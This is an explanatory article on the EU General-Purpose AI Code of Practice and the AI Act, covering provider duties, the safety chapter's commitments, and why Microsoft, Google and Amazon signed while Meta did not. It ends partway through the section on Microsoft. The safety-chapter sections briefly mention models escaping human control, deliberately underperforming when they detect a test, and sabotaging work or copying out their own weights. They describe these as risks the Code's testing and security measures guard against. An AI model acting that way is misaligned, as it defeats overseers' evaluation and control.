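# How Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta responded to the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

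## The Code of Practice and the law behind it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025. About three weeks later, new legal duties for those companies took effect under the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. Microsoft, Google and Amazon signed the Code, and Meta announced that July that it would not, but the Act applies to all four.

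### What every provider must do

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. The Commission treats the use of more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training as a first indication that a model is general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

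The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that gives its model away is still a provider, because the definition covers models supplied "for payment or free of charge", as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* points out. Under the European Commission's reading in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company also places its own model on the market when it builds the model into a system that it offers to others. A narrow exception covers purely internal uses, but it does not extend to the most capable models.

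Article 53 sets out four basic duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives their current wording. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect notices from rightsholders who exclude their works from text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on the AI Office's template, which is the only one of these items that Article 53 requires it to make public.

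Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights, architecture and usage information publicly available, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, requires the risk to be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that use the model. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or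 society as a whole.

High-impact capabilities are hard to establish while a model is still in training, so lawmakers chose a proxy that a company can calculate. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its total training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and stay below it.

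A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification and the extra duties apply. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Computation is a crude proxy for capability, since a smaller model with better training data may well be more capable than a larger one. This is presumably why lawmakers allowed exceptions to the threshold in both directions.

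Article 55 then adds four duties for the providers of these models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

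The statute sets out these duties in only a few lines, which do not specify how many evaluations are enough, who should carry them out, or when a risk is too great for release. "Adequate" cybersecurity could also be interpreted in many ways. The Code is meant to fill in these details.

### How the Code came about

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting, while civil society groups, academics and other companies may support it. Thirteen independent experts wrote this Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders included model providers, small companies, AI safety experts and rightsholders.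 The Code is therefore neither legislation nor a pledge written by the industry alone.

The experts produced three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the statutory deadline of 2 May. The providers' duties still took effect on 2 August, so a provider considering the Code had just over three weeks to read the final version, decide whether to use it and prepare.

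If the drafters could not finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the result inadequate, the law also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself through an implementing act, a form of binding secondary legislation. *Article 56* still contains that power after the 2026 amendments. If the Code had failed, the companies would therefore probably have faced binding rules that they had less say in drafting, rather than only the loose wording of the statute.

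The finished text has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider. The safety chapter sets out a detailed process for finding and limiting severe risks, and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk under Article 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the Code has twelve commitments and that the Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 finding it adequate under Article 56. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, reached the same conclusion in a separate assessment.

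When the Commission endorsed the Code, it noted the lack of formal key performance indicators, which Article 56 mentions as a way to measure what commitments achieve, but it considered the reporting commitments adequate for the time being. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the AI Office expects to coordinate updates at least every two years. Companies that signed in 2025 therefore signed a text that would probably change.

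### What a signature does and does not do

The only formal legal benefit of signing the Code is that a company may use it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The European Commission promises on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods. Signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the Code consistently.

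Signing the Code does not replace the Act or suspend any part of it. Officially, signing does not add obligations either, though Meta disputes this. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the official description of the Code as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

Some law-firm notes go further and credit the Code with a "presumption of conformity". The term has a settled meaning in EU product law. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers unless an authority shows otherwise. This shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which would be a considerable benefit to a signatory.

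Article 53(4) of the Act allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but it grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with a harmonised standard. The corresponding paragraph in Article 55, which covers systemic-risk models, has the same structure.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act adopted in July 2026, left little room for argument about the Code's legal effect. Under its recital 41, codes of practice have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not itself create rights or duties, but this one agrees with the plain wording of Articles 53 and 55. The law firm Crowell & Moring had reached much the same view when the Code came out, warning in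 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that adherence is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance.

The same amendments removed a stronger form of endorsement. The original Article 56(6), quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". Lawmakers deleted this power because they saw no strict need for formal approval, given the limited legal effect of codes. Article 53(4) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, even though the approval procedure no longer exists. The sensible reading, given in Recital 41, is that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

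A company that does not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act does not list what would count, so the company has to design its own method, explain why it satisfies Articles 53 and 55, and wait for the Commission's view. A signatory does not have to justify its method, because the Commission has already accepted the Code as a way to comply. Both still have to show that they carried out their method, so a company that signed the Code and then neglected its commitments could not rely on having signed. Nothing in Article 53 prevents a company that refused to sign from using large parts of the Code in its own approach.

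The legal duties of Meta and the three signatories are more alike than the headlines of July 2025 suggested. All four must document their models and respect copyright, and must control systemic risk if their models pose it. They differ in how they chose to show that they comply, and in whether they accepted a detailed text by outside experts as the standard for what is "adequate". The choice still matters, especially for the safety chapter, where the statute is vaguest and the Code is most specific.

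### The calendar and the fines

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including fines, began only on 2 August 2026. By the end of that month, the Commission had sent its first requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers.

Under Article 111(3), providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line. Malta's data-protection authority, in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), relays the Commission's summary that the rules become enforceable after one year for new models and after two for existing ones. The deadline depends on when the model was released, not on which company provides it. If a provider released one model in June 2025 and another in September 2025, the Commission could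 enforce the rules for the second from August 2026, but for the first only from August 2027. Anyone claiming that one of the four companies is in breach therefore has to name the model and its release date.

The 2026 amendments kept this timetable for general-purpose models but postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in certain regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Reports of a delay to the AI Act usually refer to that postponement.

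Article 101 sets the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose AI model at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, because each has a turnover far above 500 million euros, the point at which 3% equals 15 million. For a company with a turnover of 200 billion euros, the maximum would be 6 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act's duties, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. There is no separate fine for breaking a commitment in the Code, but the Commission must take commitments made under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

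### Who has signed

The Commission published the first list on 1 August 2025, with 26 companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM were on it, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The list has since grown and then shrunk. On 17 April 2026 the European Commission page showed 28 full signatories, and on 9 September 2026 it showed 21:

| Group | Full signatories on 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large US technology companies | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft |
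| Other signatories | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

Eight names disappeared from the list between the two dates, and one, AI Studio Delta, was added. Those that left, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are not known as developers of frontier models, and the Commission's page gives no reason for their departure. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have not withdrawn. In October 2026, an article on the news site Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, still included Google and Microsoft in a partial list of signatories.

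Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Like Meta, it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means, while on safety it is in the same position as Google. Article 56 expressly allows providers without systemic-risk models to limit themselves to the Article 53 duties. xAI did the reverse, and the Commission accepted it. A company that objected only to the copyright commitments, for example, could therefore have signed the safety chapter alone.

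Meta is on neither the April nor the September list, even for a single chapter. In 2026 it signed a different code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, and the European Commission lists it as a signatory alongside Google and Microsoft. That code covers the marking and labelling of AI output under Article 50 of the Act, and signing it does not commit Meta to anything in the July 2025 Code.

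## What the safety chapter requires of a company

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments, written for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared twenty jurisdictions and found none with more detailed rules for models.

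Much of the chapter depends on two terms from its glossary. "Best practice" means the method that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Where the chapter requires the state of the art, as it does for evaluations, a signatory must therefore do more than copy its competitors. It may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

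### The safety framework

Commitment 1 requires a company to write, apply and update a safety framework, which is its policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks. The framework must explain at what points in development the company will run quick tests, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what protections it will need as its models become more capable. It must also include the company's forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. A range of dates or a probability distribution is enough. If governments or other outsiders will influence whether the company goes ahead with a model, the framework must describe how.

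The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

At least every twelve months after release, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any instances where it did not and why. A serious incident or a near miss can make this assessment due sooner. The AI Office automatically receives any updated framework, with a log of the changes, but would presumably have to request the assessment.

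### The risks a signatory must look for

Under Commitment 2, every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for example because a model makes it significantly easier for malicious actors to develop such weapons.
- Loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning that a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
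- Harmful manipulation, in which persuasion or deception distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it has to consider include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material, economic security and non-human welfare. But the company decides which of these are systemic risks for its model. It could examine discrimination, conclude that it is not a systemic risk, and do no further analysis of it, as long as it tells the AI Office how it reached that conclusion.

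*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this arrangement a compromise between negotiators who wanted to focus on extreme risks and those who wanted to give fundamental rights equal attention. The four compulsory risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns, and fundamental rights appear only briefly, under manipulation.

For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. These guide the tests that follow.

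### Analysis and outside evaluation

Commitment 3 requires a signatory to analyse each risk. The signatory collects general evidence, such as research papers, incident databases and expert interviews. It then tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate need not be a number. Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" and "critical" as examples of acceptable estimates.

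The rules on testing are more demanding. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities at least as well as potential misusers could. If a plausible attacker would retrain the model or connect it to hacking tools, testing it only through an ordinary chat window would not be enough. Testers must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. Where appropriate, they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations.

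In addition to its own tests, the company must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk before release. There are two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question.
- The company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

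The exception for similar models has strict conditions. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee it causing harm in a materially different way. The exception will rarely cover a new flagship, which companies generally build to outperform the last one, but it could cover a smaller, cheaper model. It is generous in one respect, because a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference even if it never went through the chapter's process, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

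An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The company still chooses the evaluator. It is hard to say how much of its income an evaluator can get from one developer before it becomes dependent, and the chapter gives no figure.

The AI Office has begun to fill this gap. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes a July workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. The AI Office says its views may still change, but the proposal would leave companies less room to decide who is qualified.

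The analysis continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the "similarly safe or safer" exception. They must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

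Companies must also monitor the model themselves. At a July 2026 meeting of the signatories' taskforce, the AI Office explained how data on actual use could complement pre-release tests, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 requires the company to decide in advance how it will judge its results. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define "risk tiers", which are levels of danger based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

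A company might, for instance, define three tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the lowest tier if it helps a beginner write simple malware, the middle tier if it can break into an ordinary company network without help, and the highest if it can break into a well-defended power grid without help. The framework would describe the protections the company needs at each tier. For risks outside the compulsory four, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

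After testing, the company compares the results with its criteria and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities, for improvements after testing, and for users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. If not, it must first add protections and repeat the assessment, and restrict, postpone, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so it applies even to a model the company keeps in-house.

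The company chooses the tiers, the criteria and the margin. It must justify them to the AI Office, but the chapter sets no maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe and gives no common definition of a dangerous cyber capability. Two signatories could therefore get the same test result and reach different decisions while both correctly follow their own frameworks.

The AI Office has tried to limit one use of this freedom, the "marginal-risk" clause, which allows a company to release a riskier model because competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the July 2026 meeting the AI Office accepted such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The AI Office had not yet presented a final method for judging them. The chapter does not mention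 marginal-risk clauses, so the AI Office's interpretation matters more here than the wording.

### Safety and security measures

Commitment 5 requires a company to put appropriate safety measures in place throughout the model's life. These must withstand attempts to defeat them and suit the way the company distributes the model. Samwald and colleagues list options such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask, initially limiting access to vetted users, and delaying publication of the weights. None of these is compulsory on its own. A company that publishes an open-weight model has fewer options because it cannot monitor or filter what people do with copies on their own computers.

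Commitment 6 covers security, which means protecting the model from theft and unauthorised access. The company sets a "security goal" that states which attackers it must be able to resist. At a minimum, these include an outside group comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to one million euros and good attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders (including AI models that might sabotage work or copy out their own weights) and any other attackers the company expects.

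An appendix lists the measures needed to meet the security goal, including a register of every device that stores the model's weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff, and isolated environments for running models. A company may replace a measure if the alternative achieves the same objective and the company explains the change to the AI Office. These duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, and they end when the company publishes the model's weights.

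### The model report

Under Commitment 7, the company must give the AI Office a model report, the main document the Office receives about an individual model. In it, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that the AI Office can form its own impression. The company must provide more samples if the Office asks for them. It also attaches available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

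The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company immediately submits an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Only national security law can justify redactions. The company does not have to wait for approval, and the AI Office may first see the full report on the day the public gets the model.

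The company must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's justification, such as an incident or a new capability. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. This does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable replacement is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

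### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires the company to assign four responsibilities within its organisation: overseeing how it manages systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance to the board that the work is adequate. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include staff feeling able to raise concerns and the company not retaliating against those who inform the authorities.

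The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, is devoted to this one commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which assigns the four responsibilities, because that measure most needs clarification. The study interprets the text as lawyers interpret legislation, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers whether a reading is proportionate and gives the rule practical effect. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

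The text of the measure shows why this might be necessary. A company must divide responsibilities "as suitable" for its structure, but the measure also describes a particular arrangement and presumes that a company which adopts it, as appropriate for its risks, has complied. Under this arrangement, a board committee oversees risk, and the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A head of product could therefore manage a model's risks, but someone else would have to check that work.

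A company may organise itself differently, but it then loses the presumption and has to explain why its own arrangement is good enough. The framework it sends to the AI Office must describe who is responsible for what, so the Office will see that arrangement. The study does not amend the Code, but a company that departs from the checklist can probably expect questions about it.

### Incidents and records

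Under Commitment 9, a signatory must track serious incidents involving its model and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
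| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The company must report if it thinks it reasonably likely that the model caused the harm, even indirectly, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Exceptional circumstances can excuse a delay. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of its resolution.

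Commitment 10 requires a company to keep detailed documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The company must keep incident records for at least five years. It has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them.

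### An example: releasing a large model in 2027

Suppose an invented signatory called Norvane decides on 11 January 2027 to train its first model with systemic risk. It will have 300 billion parameters and be trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so Norvane knows before training begins that the model will exceed the threshold. It plans to release the model on 1 June.

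| Date in 2027 | Norvane's duties as a signatory | What it would owe if it had not signed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Notify the Commission, at the latest | The same notification by the same date |
| 22 February | Approve its framework, if it notified on the last day, and give the AI Office access within five business days | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with no set document or date |
| March to May | Analyse the four compulsory risks and any others it identifies, bring in external evaluators, and secure the weights | State-of-the-art evaluation with adversarial testing, and adequate cybersecurity, by methods of its own choice |
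| 1 June | Release the model and give the AI Office the model report | No model report, but technical documentation on request |
| 19 September | Send an initial report on a cyberattack it learned of on 14 September | Report the incident "without undue delay" |
| 17 October | Send an update, if the incident is still unresolved | Report relevant new information without undue delay |
| 1 December | Send an updated model report, unless an exception applies | Keep its documentation up to date |
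| 31 December | Send the final incident report, if it resolved the matter on 1 November | Report relevant information and corrective measures, with no separate deadline for a final report |

In May, the external evaluators find that the model can break into ordinary company networks without help. Norvane's own tests had missed this. Under Norvane's framework, a model with this ability may go only to vetted customers until better safeguards are ready. Norvane must therefore restrict the release or postpone it. If it restricts the release, it must still reassess the model with the new limits in place before 1 June.

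A non-signatory with the same result would also have to reduce the risk under Article 55, but it need not have told the AI Office beforehand what it would do then. It might not have hired external evaluators either, although the AI Office's page on evaluators links their involvement to Article 55's general duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that tested everything itself should therefore be ready to explain why that was enough.

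In the September incident, attackers use the model to break into a hospital group. If Norvane treats the attack only as a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to report it. If it has reason to suspect that the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the running of critical infrastructure, the initial report is due within two days, by 16 September. Norvane must also check whether the attack undermines the justification in its model report. For example, if customers it had vetted carried out the attack, it could hardly keep relying on the same vetting.

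### What the company decides and what outsiders can demand

Norvane made most of the important decisions itself. It defined the tiers, chose the safety margin, decided which risks beyond the four compulsory ones were systemic, and picked its evaluators and safeguards. The evaluators tested the model but could not stop its release. Norvane only had to tell the AI Office whether and how their findings influenced its decision. If Norvane had written a more permissive framework in February, the same finding in May might have led to an unrestricted release.

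Outsiders have more influence over the process and the evidence. A signatory cannot leave out any of the four compulsory risks, miss the reporting deadlines or keep its framework from the AI Office. It also cannot skip external testing just because its own team is confident. The AI Office can compare what the company promised with what it did, ask for records and additional test samples, and challenge the company's justification.

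The Commission's enforcement powers apply whether or not a company has signed the code, and they include recalling models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, Arab 48 reported. That is more than the number of signatories, so some companies that had not signed must have received requests too.

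The chapter therefore imposes substantial external obligations on procedure and disclosure, but much weaker ones on how much risk a company may accept. A signatory with very lenient risk tiers could meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model. To prevent this, the AI Office would have to argue that the tiers were not "appropriate", and it might not receive the full model report until the day of release.

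## Why Microsoft, Google and Amazon signed

Microsoft, Google and Amazon had to decide quickly whether to sign because they already had general-purpose AI models on the market. Kroet and Hess reported in *Meta won’t sign EU’s AI Code, but who will?* that the Commission wanted companies with such models to sign before 1 August 2025, while other companies could join later. All three signed in time.

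Google explained its decision in a short post that gave its hopes and reservations. Microsoft's president made a remark about signing to a reporter two weeks before the deadline, and the company's lobbying papers on earlier drafts provide some further explanation. Amazon does not appear to have given any reasons publicly.

### Google's hopes and reservations

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, announced on 30 July 2025 that Google would sign. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, he expressed hope that the Code, "as applied", would promote Europeans' access to "secure, first-rate AI tools as they become available". The words "as applied" tie Google's support to how the AI Office handles the Code in practice.

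"As they become available" refers to the delays European users have sometimes faced in getting new AI products that Americans already had. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the United States in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish data-protection regulator. Walker's argument for signing is that Europe benefits from AI only if companies can release it there promptly, and that a workable Code could help them do so.

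Walker wrote that AI could add 8%, or 1.4 trillion euros a year, to the European economy by 2034. He gave no source in the post. The two numbers imply an economy of 17.5 trillion euros, roughly the size of the EU economy in 2024. The estimate is for the spread of AI in general, not for what Europe would gain from Google's signature or lose from the Code.

The figure supports Walker's argument only to the extent that regulation causes delay. Suppose the gain grew evenly from nothing in 2024 to 1.4 trillion euros in 2034. If something delayed all of that growth by a year, output would be 140 billion euros lower in each of the ten years, a total loss of 1.4 trillion. A loss that large explains why a company that believes the estimate would care about even short delays. But a few more weeks of testing for one Google model would not delay all of that growth, because European businesses could keep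 using the previous model or a competitor's in the meantime.

Walker then said that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could "chill" the development and use of AI in Europe. He did not say which provisions he had in mind, but some in the Code could fit his description.

Google's concern about copyright is presumably with the Code's copyright chapter. EU law lets companies mine text and data that they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The chapter adds commitments on how to respect opt-outs and handle complaints, and Google seems to worry that some of these differ from the law.

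"Approvals" is harder to interpret, because the AI Office does not approve models before release. Walker may have meant a company's own decision to release a model. The safety chapter can slow that decision by requiring external evaluation and a finished framework at least two weeks before release. He may also have been thinking of the AI Act as a whole.

Under the safety chapter, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted framework and a detailed model report, which for a company like Google would contain commercially valuable information. The public would see at most a summary, so the main risks to trade secrets are a leak and the disclosures the company must make to its customers.

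Walker directed these concerns at "the AI Act and Code" together, which helps explain how Google could sign despite them. Refusing to sign would have freed the company from the Code but not from the Act.

Another reason he gave was that Google would work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate and responsive to the rapid and dynamic evolution of AI". The signatories' taskforce gives Google a place to do so, and a company that expects the rules to change has good reason to take part. Signatories could also expect fewer inspections than other providers, according to Kroet's *Google will sign up to EU’s AI Code despite concerns*.

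Google took the same approach a year later with the content-labelling code. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) wrote that this signature built on the one from 2025. She also warned that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification, and promised to work with regulators on practical solutions.

### From "wrong direction" to a signature

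Google had been much more critical a few months earlier. In February 2025, when the Code was in its second draft, Walker called it a "step in the wrong direction", according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. By July, he said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than the Code had at the start.

Google had also lobbied in Germany, which requires lobbyists to register their contacts with parliament and government. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024) lists six papers that Google's German subsidiary sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. The papers total 130 pages, 102 of them in one document for the economy ministry. Google said it wanted the Code's commitments to be ones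 that companies could carry out and that matched the legal rules for model providers.

The text moved in the direction that companies wanted, for example on data that AI providers obtain from others. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains that an earlier version asked providers to check the copyright position before contracting for a dataset and, for private datasets, to seek assurances that the supplier complied with EU copyright law. Under the third draft, a provider only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's web crawlers had followed robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website. The final copyright chapter has no separate duty of this kind.

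Trade bodies noticed the change but were not satisfied. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that in the spring of 2025, twelve European digital associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction". The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the final version simpler than the first drafts, closer to the wording of the law and easier for companies to apply, but still objected to broad but vague testing duties. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), a trade body to which Microsoft belongs, saw "welcome improvements" that made the Code more flexible and workable.

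Critics of the industry attribute the same changes to lobbying. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had lobbied the Commission to water down the Code and had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported their findings in the spring, before the final text was published. If they are right, the July signatures show less willingness to accept outside rules than they seem to, because the companies had already helped to weaken those rules.

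This claim is hard to test for Google because the register entry shows how much the company lobbied but not how the drafters responded. Microsoft's papers allow a closer comparison.

### Microsoft's remark and its lobbying papers

On 18 July 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters: "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents." He said Microsoft's goal was "to find a way to be supportive", and that one thing it really welcomed was "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry" (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*).

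This explanation is thin, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a fuller one when it signed two weeks later. Smith's only specific point was about the relationship with the regulator, and he did not mention the Code's content. His remark fits how Microsoft wanted to appear in Europe that year. Kroet and Hess recalled that Smith had earlier said the company wanted to be "a voice of reason" as geopolitical tensions rose.

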